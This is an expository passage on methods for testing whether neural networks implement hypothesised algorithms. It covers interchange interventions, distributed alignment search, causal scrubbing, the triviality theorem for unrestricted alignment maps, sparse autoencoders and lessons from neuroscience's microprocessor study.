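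With only 16 possible inputs, a researcher can check all 256 combinations of base and source for each variable. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, describe a similar handmade network that takes three shapes instead of two numbers. It has 81 possible inputs and 531,441 combinations of a base with a separate source for each of the two variables. They provide code that verifies the condition for every permitted intervention. For a language model, a researcher can test only a sample of the combinations.

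### Scoring a hypothesis that is partly right

Trained networks rarely meet the condition exactly, so researchers use a graded measure, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). It is the fraction of interchange interventions tried after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. IIA is more lenient than the condition because it compares only the final outputs, not the whole translated state.

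Suppose a researcher guesses the right algorithm for the handmade network but aligns B₁ with h₁ alone. This unit is 1 for the pair (1,0), but it is 0 for (0,1) and for matching pairs. If the source is (0,1),(0,0) and the base is (1,1),(0,0), inserting the source's value of h₁ changes nothing in the network, while the algorithm's answer switches to "different". The network and the algorithm agree in 176 of the 256 combinations, which gives an IIA of 0.69.

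That is a poor score, because replacing a unit that had no influence at all would have given 0.5. Replacing such a unit never changes the network's output, and in half of the combinations the algorithm's answer doesn't change either, because the first pairs of base and source stand in the same relation. An IIA therefore means little unless it is compared with the score that a useless alignment would get on the same interventions. IIA also depends on which interventions the researcher samples. If base and source are always the same input, it equals the network's ordinary accuracy.

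The score alone does not show that only the mapping assumption was wrong, just as a failed prediction about the brain does not. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* identifies a clear limitation of the early studies: researchers had to work out themselves which alignments to test and could miss a structure that was there.

### Why single units can be the wrong place to look

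Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, trained networks on the task with two pairs, representing each object by a random vector. The networks made no errors when tested on vectors that had not occurred in training. The researchers then looked for groups of units that could stand for the two relations, trying one window of neighbouring units after another. In the first layer, the best alignment reached an IIA of 0.60, where 0.5 is chance.

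To explain how such a search can fail, they use a tiny network that computes whether two inputs are both 1. Its two units hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂  h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8, which happens only for the input (1,1). The natural hypothesis is that the network keeps the two inputs as separate variables and combines them at the end. We can test this with (0,1) as the base and (1,1) as the source. If h₁ carries the first input, replacing h₁'s value on the base with its value on the source should change the answer to "true". h₁ and h₂ are −0.34 and 0.94 on the base, and 0.60 and 1.28 on the source. After the replacement they are 0.60 and 0.94. Their sum is 1.54, so the answer remains "false".

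Suppose the researcher now rotates the pair of units back by 20 degrees before intervening. In the new coordinates, the base is (0,1) and the source is (1,1). Replacing the first coordinate gives (1,1), and undoing the rotation gives unit values of 0.60 and 1.28. They add up to 1.88, so the answer is "true", as the hypothesis predicts. The network keeps the two inputs separate along directions that each combine both units. The earlier intervention failed on the same network because the researcher 's coordinates did not match those directions.

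### Learning the rotation

A layer with hundreds of units has far too many rotations to try by hand. Distributed alignment search, the method that Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced, learns one by gradient descent, the same procedure of small corrections that trains the network itself. Let b and s be the layer's activation vectors on the base and the source, R a rotation, and P the operation that keeps the first k coordinates of a vector and sets the rest to zero. The vector that replaces b is

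b* = R⁻¹(P R s + (I − P) R b)

where I leaves a vector unchanged. In other words, the method rotates both vectors, takes the first k coordinates from the source and the rest from the base, and rotates the result back. The remaining layers run on b*. The algorithm supplies the output that the network should now give, and the training procedure adjusts R to make that output more likely. The weights of the network stay fixed, and so does the algorithm. With two variables, each gets its own block of coordinates and can have its own source.

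The researchers did this for three algorithms, all of which solve the task perfectly. The table gives the best IIA for the first layer.

| Variables in the algorithm | Learned rotation | Search over neighbouring units | Units closest to the learned rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both relations | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| First relation only | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

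The first row is the main finding. None of the tested groups of individual units matched the two relations, but after a rotation the match was perfect. The search covered only neighbouring units and missed the alignment in the last column that scored 0.73, so it did not rule out every possible group. The second row is expected, because a network that represents both relations also represents the first. The third row shows that the method can fail to find a match, since no rotation could make the network behave as though it stored the first object and left all the comparing until the end.

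The scores are somewhat inflated because they are the best of three training runs and the researchers measured them on the same interventions they used to fit the rotation. A flexible enough search might also find a rotation that produces the right outputs in a network with no relevant structure. To test for this, the researchers applied the method to networks with random weights, which answer at chance. The IIA did not rise above chance in small networks, but it did when the layer had many times more units than the input had dimensions, because a very large random layer contains some directions that happen to push the output the right way.

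Their second experiment shows that a label can be wrong even when the IIA is perfect. They used BERT, an early transformer, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car" in place of "taxi", and adding "not" to the sentences reverses the direction of the inference. The proposed algorithm has one variable for whether the first word implies the second and one for whether the sentences contain a negation. In the ninth of BERT's twelve layers, the method found a rotation with an IIA of 1.00 for the two variables.

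The researchers then learned a second rotation inside the part of BERT assigned to the relation between the words, looking for a portion that encoded only which word the first sentence contained. They found one, with an IIA of up to 0.98. This part of BERT therefore held the two words separately, and swapping both of them also swapped the relation. The first rotation alone would have wrongly suggested that BERT had already computed the relation. For the networks trained on pairs of objects, the same test gave scores around 0.5, which suggests that they had computed the relation and no longer kept the objects in that part of the layer.

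### Causal scrubbing

A second method instead makes replacements that should leave the network's performance unchanged. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022, starts from a graph of the network's computation, a simpler graph that interprets it, and a correspondence between their nodes. The correspondence links a part of the network to a variable but does not specify how to translate one into the other. If two inputs give a variable the same value, the activations of the linked part should be interchangeable. In the handmade network, for example, swapping the values of h₁ and h₂ for the pair (1,0) with those for (0,1) should not affect performance. Parts that correspond to no variable should not matter, so their activations can come from any input.

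The procedure starts at the output and works backwards. At each node it draws a random input that agrees with the original input on the relevant variable, uses the activation from that input, and does the same for the nodes that feed into it. A single run of the network may therefore combine activations from dozens of inputs. If the hypothesis is right, the network should still perform about as well as before. The mistaken alignment of B₁ with h₁ alone fails this test too. The procedure would treat h₂ as irrelevant and take its value from random inputs, and the handmade network would then answer correctly only 11 times in 16 on average.

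Redwood Research first applied the method to a small transformer that judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced. The researchers believed that three attention heads, components that move information between token positions, pass the important information to the output. They thought two of the heads check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of both kinds, while the third checks that no parenthesis closes before it has opened. A score of 0% means the loss equals the loss with shuffled labels, and 100% means it equals the intact model's loss. Adding an account of how the first two heads get their information gave 88%, adding one for the third head gave 84%, and adding both gave 72%.

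More detailed hypotheses tend to score lower because they allow more replacements. A hypothesis that treated the entire network as one variable would allow no informative replacements and would score 100%, so a score can be interpreted only if we know how detailed the hypothesis is.

This complicates the second result, on induction, the tendency of language models to continue a repeated sequence the way it went before. The standard account of how a two-layer model does this recovered only 35% of the performance. Letting information flow along additional paths raised the score to 86%. Some of the gain presumably came from a better description of the model, but some may have come from replacing fewer activations. The 35% score is easier to interpret, because it shows that a widely accepted explanation left most of the performance unexplained.

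Causal scrubbing works poorly with continuous variables because it exchanges activations only between inputs with exactly equal values. In the example of money now or later, with k = 0.01, it could exchange $36 in 50 days with $48 in 100 days, since both are worth $24 today, but most questions in a realistic set would have no exact match. Causal scrubbing also cannot distinguish two variables that always vary together in the data. Interchange interventions have the same limitation unless the researcher can construct inputs in which one variable changes without the other.

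### What the researcher still chooses

Both methods start from a given algorithm. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where" because the researcher first decides what the network might be computing and then searches for where it does so. The methods can therefore score only algorithms that someone has thought of.

In distributed alignment search, the researcher also picks the layer, the token position and the number of coordinates for each variable. These choices can change the result. In the smaller of the networks trained on pairs of objects, the IIA for the two relations was 0.88 with one coordinate each and 1.00 with eight. For BERT, the researchers tested only the position used to produce the final answer, because a rotation covering all positions would have been too large to learn. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a version that also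 learns the number of coordinates, and applied it to the language model Alpaca.

Causal scrubbing requires no rotation, but the researcher has to divide the network into parts and name the ones that matter. With either method, the researcher must also choose which inputs to draw from and how high a score is needed to accept the hypothesis. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues define approximate abstraction relative to a cutoff without saying what it should be. Redwood Research admits to an inconsistency, because its method allows only replacements that would do no harm if the hypothesis were true, yet its researchers accept hypotheses that do not fully preserve performance.

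Few people have used causal scrubbing. Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop it, later wrote that its main contribution was negative results, which led the team to give up interpretability a few months afterwards. He suspects that others avoided it partly because it is awkward to implement and makes their explanations look bad. A commenter replied that the method had confirmed explanations of several very small models, including some that do modular arithmetic.

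IIA and learned rotations have become more common. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses IIA as its measure of how faithfully an algorithm describes a network. Geiger, Harding and Icard list studies of arithmetic, factual recall, sentiment and game playing that look for variables along linear directions. They warn that a search trained on a narrow set of inputs may find a variable that exists only for those inputs, a risk that grows as the search methods become more powerful. (Researchers also disagree about what a successful replacement shows about the way a network normally works.)

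The most consequential choice is which kind of alignment map to allow. A rotation gives each variable its own coordinates, so it cannot separate more variables than the layer has dimensions, although networks may well store more concepts than that. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (Englberger and Dhami, 2025) extends the theory to such cases, for instance three concepts that lie along three directions in a plane. Other researchers want to allow curved maps, because some networks have been shown to store information in ways that no rotation can separate. The definition of causal abstraction permits any reversible map, but *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if all such maps are allowed, any algorithm can be matched to any network under fairly weak assumptions.

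## Proofs that an unrestricted mapping fits any algorithm

The theorem of Sutter and colleagues revives an old dispute in philosophy. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 attacked the idea that a physical system runs a program whenever someone can map its states onto the program's states. If that were enough, almost everything would run every program. Suppose a program passes through the states A, B, A, B while a rock in the sun warms from 10 to 13 degrees. If 10 and 12 degrees count as A, and 11 and 13 degrees count as B, the rock goes through the program's states in the right order. Philosophers call arguments of this kind triviality arguments. If even a rock runs every program, a psychologist's claim that the brain runs a particular one is empty.

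As Geiger, Harding and Icard recount, David Chalmers replied in 1996 that the mapping must respect causal structure. For programs whose state has several components, he required each component to correspond to its own part of the physical system, and the parts to affect one another as the components do. In the algorithm for two pairs of objects, for example, changing B₁ changes the answer. A rock that ran this algorithm would need one part for B₁ and another for the answer, and changing the first part would have to change the second.

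Causal abstraction is demanding and makes Chalmers's requirement precise, but it does not end the dispute if researchers may use any reversible alignment map. Geiger, Harding and Icard regard the theorem as a stronger triviality argument than the earlier ones, one that plausibly applies to every causal account philosophers had proposed.

### A circuit that never uses the variable

Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a small circuit that shows how a wrong algorithm can pass a causal test. The circuit takes two pairs of objects as input and has two intermediate variables. D₁ is 1 if the first pair matches. D₂ is the final answer, computed from all four objects in one step. The output copies D₂, and nothing in the circuit uses D₁.

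Most people would deny that this circuit runs the algorithm that finds B₁ and B₂ and then compares them. But suppose a researcher defines B₁ as D₁, and B₂ as 1 if D₁ and D₂ are equal and 0 otherwise. B₂ then correctly indicates whether the second pair matches. The recoding is reversible, since B₁ is D₁ and comparing B₁ with B₂ gives D₂.

If both pairs match, D₁, D₂, B₁ and B₂ are all 1. Suppose the researcher sets B₁ to 0 and leaves B₂ at 1. In the circuit, this means setting both D₁ and D₂ to 0, because B₂ = 1 requires them to be equal. The output switches to "different", as the algorithm predicts. It does so only because the map changed D₂ along with D₁, so the map performed the comparison that the circuit was supposed to perform.

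A rotation could not have done this, because it only forms weighted sums of D₁ and D₂, and comparing a weighted sum of two bits with a single cutoff cannot show whether the bits are equal.

### What the theorem assumes

Sutter and colleagues prove that a map with this defect is available for practically any algorithm. They make five assumptions:

- It is possible to list the inputs one by one, as with texts and digital images.
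- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so every layer keeps all the information about the input.
- In every layer, for each possible answer, there is some activation vector from which the rest of the network gives that answer without a tie.
- The network is deep and wide enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own unit, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
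- The network answers every input correctly.

Under these assumptions, a reversible alignment map exists for any algorithm that solves the same task as the network and fits into it. With this map, every interchange intervention on the network has the same effect as the corresponding intervention on the algorithm.

The assumptions are fairly realistic. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost certainly satisfies the second, ignoring numerical rounding. The third can fail because some language models have words in their vocabulary that no activation vector can make the most likely output, but this seems to be rare in practice. The last is strict, since a single wrong answer violates it.

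### Why a perfect map exists

The proof relies on there being far more possible activation vectors than inputs. We can follow it for the task with two pairs, numbering the inputs from 1 to 16. Let input 5 be (1,1),(0,0) and input 9 be (1,0),(1,0).

In the chosen layer, no two inputs share an activation vector, so the map can translate each vector into a list of three labels, each of which identifies the input. One position in the list stands for B₁, another for B₂, and the third is spare. For example, the map translates the activation vector of input 5 into 5, 5, 5. The label 5 in the position for B₁ is enough to look up the value of B₁, which is 1 because the first pair of input 5 matches.

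With input 5 as the base and input 9 as the source, copying the label for B₁ changes the list to 9, 5, 5. No input produces this list, so the map can translate it back into any unused activation vector. The algorithm outputs "different", because B₁ is now 0 and B₂ is still 1. The proof therefore uses a vector from which the remaining layers also output "different", which the third assumption guarantees exists. Shifting that vector slightly leaves the output unchanged, so there are uncountably many suitable vectors but only countably many lists of labels, and the map never runs out of vectors. For algorithms with variables in several layers, the proof repeats the construction layer by layer.

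The fifth assumption is needed because no map can correct the network's own answer when the base and the source are the same input.

This construction works whether or not the network compares the pairs. It would also work for an algorithm that stores the first object and leaves all comparisons until the end. The right answers come from a lookup table inside the map, and whoever builds the table must already know how the network responds to every vector. Sutter and colleagues describe the result as a form of extreme overfitting.

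### Untrained networks that pass the test

A map can exist without anyone being able to find it, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn such maps from examples. They used distributed alignment search but replaced its rotation with a reversible neural network whose size they could vary.

They began with the two pairs of objects and a small network with three layers of 16 units, which got more than 99% of the answers right. When they used rotations, the IIA for the algorithm with both relations fell substantially in the third layer. A researcher would conclude that the relations were easier to find in the earlier layers. When they used the reversible network as the map, the IIA was close to perfect in all three layers, so the results no longer supported that conclusion. They then applied their most complex map to the first layer of the same kind of network before any training, when its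 weights were still random. The IIA exceeded 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

The second task was to identify who receives an object. A typical text introduces Juana and Kristi and ends with "Kristi gave it to", so the correct next word is "Juana". The proposed algorithm records in a single intermediate variable whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. The researchers tested this algorithm on Pythia, a family of language models, using models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. For untrained models of every size, they learned maps that reached an IIA of 100%.

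An untrained model can't do the task, but its activations contain the names and their order. The map can presumably compute the recipient from these and then produce a vector that the remaining random layers turn into the right name. The theorem does not cover such a model. The model also cannot satisfy the full definition of causal abstraction, because when the base and source are identical, it would give its own wrong answer. It could still score perfectly on a sample of other interventions.

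Even after training, the algorithm could still be aligned with the models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learned the task, though less accurately than with their untrained versions. Sutter and colleagues suspect that the activations of small models become concentrated in a few directions late in training, which makes it harder for a map to extract the names. A researcher can avoid these cases by first checking that a model can do the task. But this check doesn't help with models that can do the task, which are the ones the theorem is about.

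One algorithm for the two pairs of objects, which stores only the identity of the first object, stayed near 50% with every type of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their reversible network, because further tests suggested that the activations still contained the first object's identity. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite the difficulty of learning the maps as a sign of how contrived the maps are. That seems fair for this algorithm but not for the others, for which ordinary training found nearly perfect maps. The difficulty of learning a map therefore protects against false matches to some extent, but not reliably.

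### Linear maps and what they miss

If researchers allow only linear maps, such as rotations, a hypothesis can again fail the test. The Pythia model with 410 million parameters began to identify recipients at around training step 3,000. When the map was a reversible network with eight layers, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was nearly perfect at every stage, including before the model was trained. With a linear map, IIA rose roughly in step with the model's performance and came close to perfect only at the end of training.

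This is how a useful test should behave, and Sutter and colleagues are inclined to take it as evidence that the model stores the variable linearly, though they admit they can't justify this formally. The linear map also sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did, so the map may itself have learned part of the task.

Linear maps can miss a variable that is present. Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to repeat sequences of symbols. The networks stored each symbol as a direction and its position as an order of magnitude. If the same symbol occurs twice, both occurrences lie along one line, and no rotation can give them separate coordinates. A researcher who used only rotations would get a low score and might reject the correct algorithm.

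Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Linear maps may miss variables, but unrestricted maps can fit any algorithm, and researchers have no principle for deciding how much complexity to allow in between. Researchers studying probes faced the same question earlier. They proposed limiting what a probe can memorise, or reporting its accuracy together with its complexity, but never agreed on an answer. Neuroscientists usually fit linear mappings between brain recordings and computational models, but some consider these too permissive and others too restrictive.

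It is hard to estimate how much researchers miss in practice by restricting themselves to linear maps. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no case in which a pretrained large language model stores a causal variable non-linearly (researchers dispute a reported case in a smaller model trained on the board game Othello). This is only mildly reassuring, since the many studies they list used linear maps to look for variables.

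### Several algorithms in one network

Even without complicated maps, a perfect score may not identify one algorithm. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained tiny networks to compute logical functions such as XOR, which is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. Many algorithms compute XOR. One checks whether at least one input is true and whether both are, then combines the results. Another checks separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first". These algorithms always give the same answers, but their intermediate variables differ.

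The study used a network with two hidden layers of three units each, small enough to search exhaustively. It tested two algorithms for XOR by trying every way of assigning their intermediate variables to groups of units. Of these assignments, 159 had perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), including some for each algorithm. The study also worked in the opposite direction, first finding parts of the network that could compute XOR on their own and then interpreting their units as logical operations. This search found 85 such parts, with an average of about 536 interpretations each.

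The count of 159 makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is. The researchers count one algorithm found in two places as two incompatible explanations, but a network that passes a value from one layer to the next holds that value in both layers. The more serious finding is that two different algorithms fitted perfectly. Restricting the maps to rotations would not have prevented this, because the researchers' maps used no rotations.

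Larger networks allowed more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two to five units, the median number of perfect assignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four functions. Language models also have to do many things with the same units, so they may allow fewer explanations. But they are also vastly larger, and nobody can search them exhaustively. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger networks has to show why.

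Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different basic quantities but make identical predictions. Either algorithm for XOR might equally satisfy an engineer who only wants to control a network, but not a researcher who wants to know which steps the network takes.

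Two papers from 2026 address which differences between explanations matter. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) considers variables that each occupy a block of several coordinates. Two training runs may learn the same blocks with different coordinates inside them, but the paper proves that any reversible recoding within the blocks preserves every causal abstraction built on them. Moving the coordinates to new positions also preserves these abstractions, provided that the researcher keeps track of which block belongs to which variable.

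A recoding that mixes blocks breaks at least one such abstraction, though it may leave a particular one intact. Their example, which closely resembles the circuit with D₁ and D₂, replaces one of two bits with a bit that records whether the two differ. Setting the original bit to 0 then requires copying the other bit's current value into the new bit, so the intervention no longer fixes one block at a chosen value. Requiring each variable to keep its own block would rule out such recodings, but only after a researcher has chosen the starting blocks, and the theorem does not help with that choice.

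In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two networks use the same algorithm, without first having to identify that algorithm. They make variants of each network by changing components that do not contribute to the task, and measure how well a linear transformation can turn the activations of one network into those of another. If networks A and B share an algorithm, a variant of A should be no more similar to A than B is. The score is 1 if the variant is more similar in half of the comparisons, as expected by chance, and 0 if it is more similar in all of them.

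To check the score, Sun and Toneva built networks by hand that decide whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sorted the list and two counted its items. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, while pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged 0.01. They then compared Pythia models with GPT-2 models on the task of identifying the recipient. Earlier studies had found that the two families solve this task differently. The score averaged 0.13 between the families, compared with 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other.

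The method can therefore separate algorithms that give the same answers. To do so, it assumes that networks with the same algorithm have linearly related activations, which is the kind of assumption the dilemma concerns. It also requires the researcher to know which components don't matter. For Pythia and GPT-2, that knowledge came from earlier attempts to interpret the models.

### Predicting answers to new inputs

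Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem but do not restrict what counts as running an algorithm. If an explanation is supposed to specify how to control a system, and what would happen if one of its variables had a different value, they see nothing wrong with an unrestricted map. Such a map provides perfect control in principle, and a researcher can change one variable while leaving the others as they were. They therefore accept that a network implements every algorithm that some map can align with it, but they hold that not all of these implementations explain much.

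Their reason is that people rarely want to explain only the behaviour they have already observed. Suppose a child can judge a pair of shapes and a pair of faces. If the child works out whether each pair matches and compares the results, we can expect the child to succeed when arrows replace the faces, as long as the child can tell up from down. A child who fails with arrows probably did not have a general notion of sameness. Similarly, the variable for the second pair in a network is informative if the network itself assigns it the right value for new objects. We have no reason to expect this if the map has little to do with how the network works.

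On this view, researchers should judge a map by whether it helps them predict what the network does with new inputs. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried this with the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They wanted to predict whether its answers would be correct after they changed an input feature that should not affect the task.

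The researchers first used distributed alignment search on ordinary inputs to find the activations that carry the variables of a known algorithm. In the task of identifying the recipient, the variable was whether the recipient's name came first or second. To assess the model's answer to a new text, they took the activations that carry this variable and inserted them into runs on other texts, which the model had answered correctly. If the model had chosen the first name in the new text, the inserted activations should make it choose the first name in the other texts too. If the insertions reliably had this effect, the researchers predicted that the answer to the new text was correct.

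The table compares this method with two others on three of the ten changes tested. One of these uses the probability the model gives to its own answer, and the other uses a probe trained to recognise correct answers from the activations at the last token. A score is the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. Where a method had several versions, the table gives the best.

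| Task and change | Model's accuracy before and after | Inserted variable | Model's confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient, names in another language | 98%, 83% | 0.997 | 0.767 | 0.607 |
| Is a price within a range, other currency | 96%, 91% | 0.856 | 0.631 | 0.627 |
| Multiple-choice exam, distracting text | 65%, 55% | 0.810 | 0.770 | 0.694 |

The method was the best in eight of the ten cases. Its advantage was small on the exam, where the researchers could specify only a very incomplete algorithm because the questions come from many subjects and have little in common except their format. Plenty of information in the activations correlates with correct answers on familiar inputs, but much less of it helps produce them. On ordinary questions about prices in dollars, the probe scored 0.955 and the inserted variable scored 0.907. Changing the currency reduced the probe's score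 to 0.627, little better than chance, while the inserted variable lost only about 0.05.

Huang and colleagues also compared these predictions with IIA. Variables with a higher IIA generally gave better predictions, but this pattern did not hold when the IIA was close to 1. Some activations in early layers had a high IIA but predicted poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not its final answer is right. The researchers suggest that when two places have a similar IIA, one should prefer the one that gives better predictions. This would help to choose between some of the explanations that IIA alone cannot separate. But they used only linear maps, so their experiments do not show that more flexible maps would have predicted worse.

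Sutter and colleagues agree that generalisation is important. Their theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. In a further experiment on identifying the recipient, they trained a flexible map on texts with one set of names and tested it on texts with other names. The IIA was low, which showed that the map did not generalise to new names.

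But their main results also came from inputs that the maps had not seen in training. The maps for the untrained language models reached 100% on new texts and failed only when the names were new as well. Whether a map generalises depends on how different the new inputs are, so the researcher has to decide how different they should be before seeing the score. Success with new names would not prove that the map was right either. A larger reversible network, trained on enough names, might learn to identify recipients by itself and pass the test even if the language model can't identify them.

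Requiring maps to generalise rules out the lookup table used in the proof, because the table has no rule for inputs it doesn't contain. But this requirement cannot be used to distinguish algorithms that agree on every input and every intervention the researcher can test. The XOR network has only four inputs, apart from noise, and both algorithms fit all of them.

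## Tests on systems that are fully accessible and already understood

Two different algorithms fitted the XOR network perfectly, even though the researchers could read and change any number in it. People who reject the comparison with brain science usually do so because of this kind of access. They reason that if researchers can inspect every part of a system, perhaps they can look at what the parts do without needing the mapping assumption.

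### Reading values, changing them and knowing which ones matter

Chris Olah, who studies the insides of artificial networks, listed his field's advantages over brain science in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). A researcher can record how every neuron in a network responds to millions of images, without noise, and return to the same neurons later. The researcher also has the weights. A connectome, the wiring diagram of a brain, would show which neurons are connected but, as *Visualizing Weights* points out, not whether a connection excites or inhibits, or how strongly.

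Brain scientists have only part of this access. fMRI measures neural activity indirectly, and electrodes record from few cells. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) reports that most recordings covered hundreds of neurons for tens of minutes. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) notes that researchers can record almost every neuron at once only in very small animals, such as the worm *C. elegans*. In some animals, researchers can also use light to switch chosen neurons on or off (optogenetics), but they cannot set a whole population of neurons to exact values.

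Access to internal activity can settle questions that no amount of behavioural data could. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, compare two small networks, one with feedback loops and the other a simple chain. Both give the same outputs with the same probabilities when they respond, so experiments on inputs and outputs can never distinguish them. Recording one internal unit takes about 17 trials to reach average odds of 20 to 1 for the right network, and recording all four units takes about four trials.

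Changing values can answer questions that reading them cannot. In another of their examples, two units of a five-unit network are not recorded, and the activity of the other units depends only on the product of the two units' reliabilities. Reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 would therefore produce the same data as 0.64 and 0.5, no matter how long the recording lasted. Intervening on one of the two units distinguishes these possibilities.

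In both examples, the researchers had fully specified the candidates, so they could calculate what each would do. Researchers don't get such candidates just by having access to a language model. A 32-layer model with 4,000 components in its residual stream computes 64 million component values for a 500-token text, and a researcher can read and change all of them without knowing which ones matter. Olah concedes that nobody knows the range of functions a neuron might perform, so researchers can't just list a few and design an experiment to distinguish them. Geiger and colleagues imagine scientists with unlimited power to record and alter brain activity, and note that many authors expect these scientists would still be far from explaining thought.

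### Looking first

Not having any candidates can also be a reason to explore. The most popular tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild an activation vector x as a sum of directions:

x ≈ z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_M a_M

There can be many more directions than x has components, but only a few of the z values can be nonzero for any one input. Each z, with its direction a, is called a feature. Researchers work out what a feature stands for only after it has been found, usually by giving a language model some texts for which its z is high and some for which it is low, and asking what the first group has in common.

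A researcher who had never thought of present value could apply this method to the small transformer that chooses between money now and money later, and might find a feature that rises with the amount and falls with the delay. The researcher would then get the hypothesis about V from the network.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that sparse autoencoders are best at finding unknown concepts. Researchers who already knew which concept they were looking for had found them disappointing. In 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, a classifier trained on the autoencoders' features did no better than one trained on the original activations. This is unsurprising, because the features contain less information than the activations they were trained to rebuild. But researchers must already have a concept in mind to train an ordinary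 classifier. They have used sparse autoencoders to find concepts that predict how many people engage with a news headline, and concepts that a language model represents after it has written the first line of a poem.

It is less clear whether the features belong to the network or to the autoencoder. Two autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random starting weights learn partly different features, and a broad feature in a small autoencoder may split into several narrow ones in a larger one. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume that a network builds each vector from a few directions out of a larger set. They prove that if the inputs are varied enough, this set is the only efficient one. A smaller set could describe the same vectors only by using at least twice as many directions for some input.

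The researchers used this assumption to make predictions about autoencoders of different sizes, and tested the predictions on two large models that turn texts into vectors. About 70% of the features in autoencoders with roughly 4,000 features reappeared in all five of the larger sizes, up to 131,000. Autoencoders trained on different kinds of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features. With principal component analysis, an older method, the overlap was mostly zero and never above 15%. Much of what autoencoders find therefore doesn't depend on a particular training run. To show this, the researchers still had to state an assumption about how networks store information and derive from it predictions that could have failed.

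Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, argue that the choice to study neurons, features, circuits or subspaces is always a hypothesis. Researchers tend to assume that a network is organised at whatever level their method gave good results. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers could decode task variables from a population of neurons even after excluding the individually selective ones. A search for selective neurons would have missed the information in the rest of the population. Similarly, independently trained autoencoders may learn different individual features even though groups of those features occupy the same subspaces.

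A sparse autoencoder is also designed to find one particular kind of structure. Csordás and colleagues trained recurrent networks to repeat symbols, and the networks stored the symbols' positions as orders of magnitude. An autoencoder might well find the symbols in these networks but miss their positions. When an autoencoder does find a feature, the label a researcher gives it is a mapping assumption made after examining the network instead of before. As with a probe, the label's accuracy on further texts would not show that the network uses the concept.

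### A microprocessor as a laboratory animal

Jonas and Kording wanted to know how much the usual methods of neuroscience would reveal if the data were perfect. They applied these methods to the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I, which is nearly identical to the one in an early Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed its wiring, so a simulation could reproduce the state of each of its 3,510 transistors. As "behaviours", Jonas and Kording used three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and simulated ten seconds of each without a player.

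Engineers know how this chip works. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers in two registers, which are small internal stores. The adder is made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. A successful analysis would have recovered at least some of this hierarchy.

The lesion study forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. It found that 1,560 transistors were necessary for all three games, 200 for two and 186 for only one. The transistors serve simple functions such as addition, which any program can use, so a neuroscientist who concluded from these results that the chip has *Donkey Kong* transistors would be wrong. The results for these three games would probably not generalise to a fourth.

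To imitate recordings from neurons, Jonas and Kording counted a spike each time a transistor switched from off to on. They plotted how often each one spiked against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but none of the five examples they present is directly involved in setting it. The tuning probably arose because both brightness and the chip's activity differ between stages of the game.

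They also averaged the activity over small regions of the chip, much as a voxel averages over neurons. The averages had rhythms like those of real brain signals, although in the chip these rhythms are by-products. They used Granger causality to test whether past activity in one region helps predict activity in another. The method correctly suggested that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations, but for *Pitfall* it missed the influence in the opposite direction.

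Finally, they reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns and compared these with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Some patterns closely followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These findings are true, but they don't explain much about how the chip processes information.

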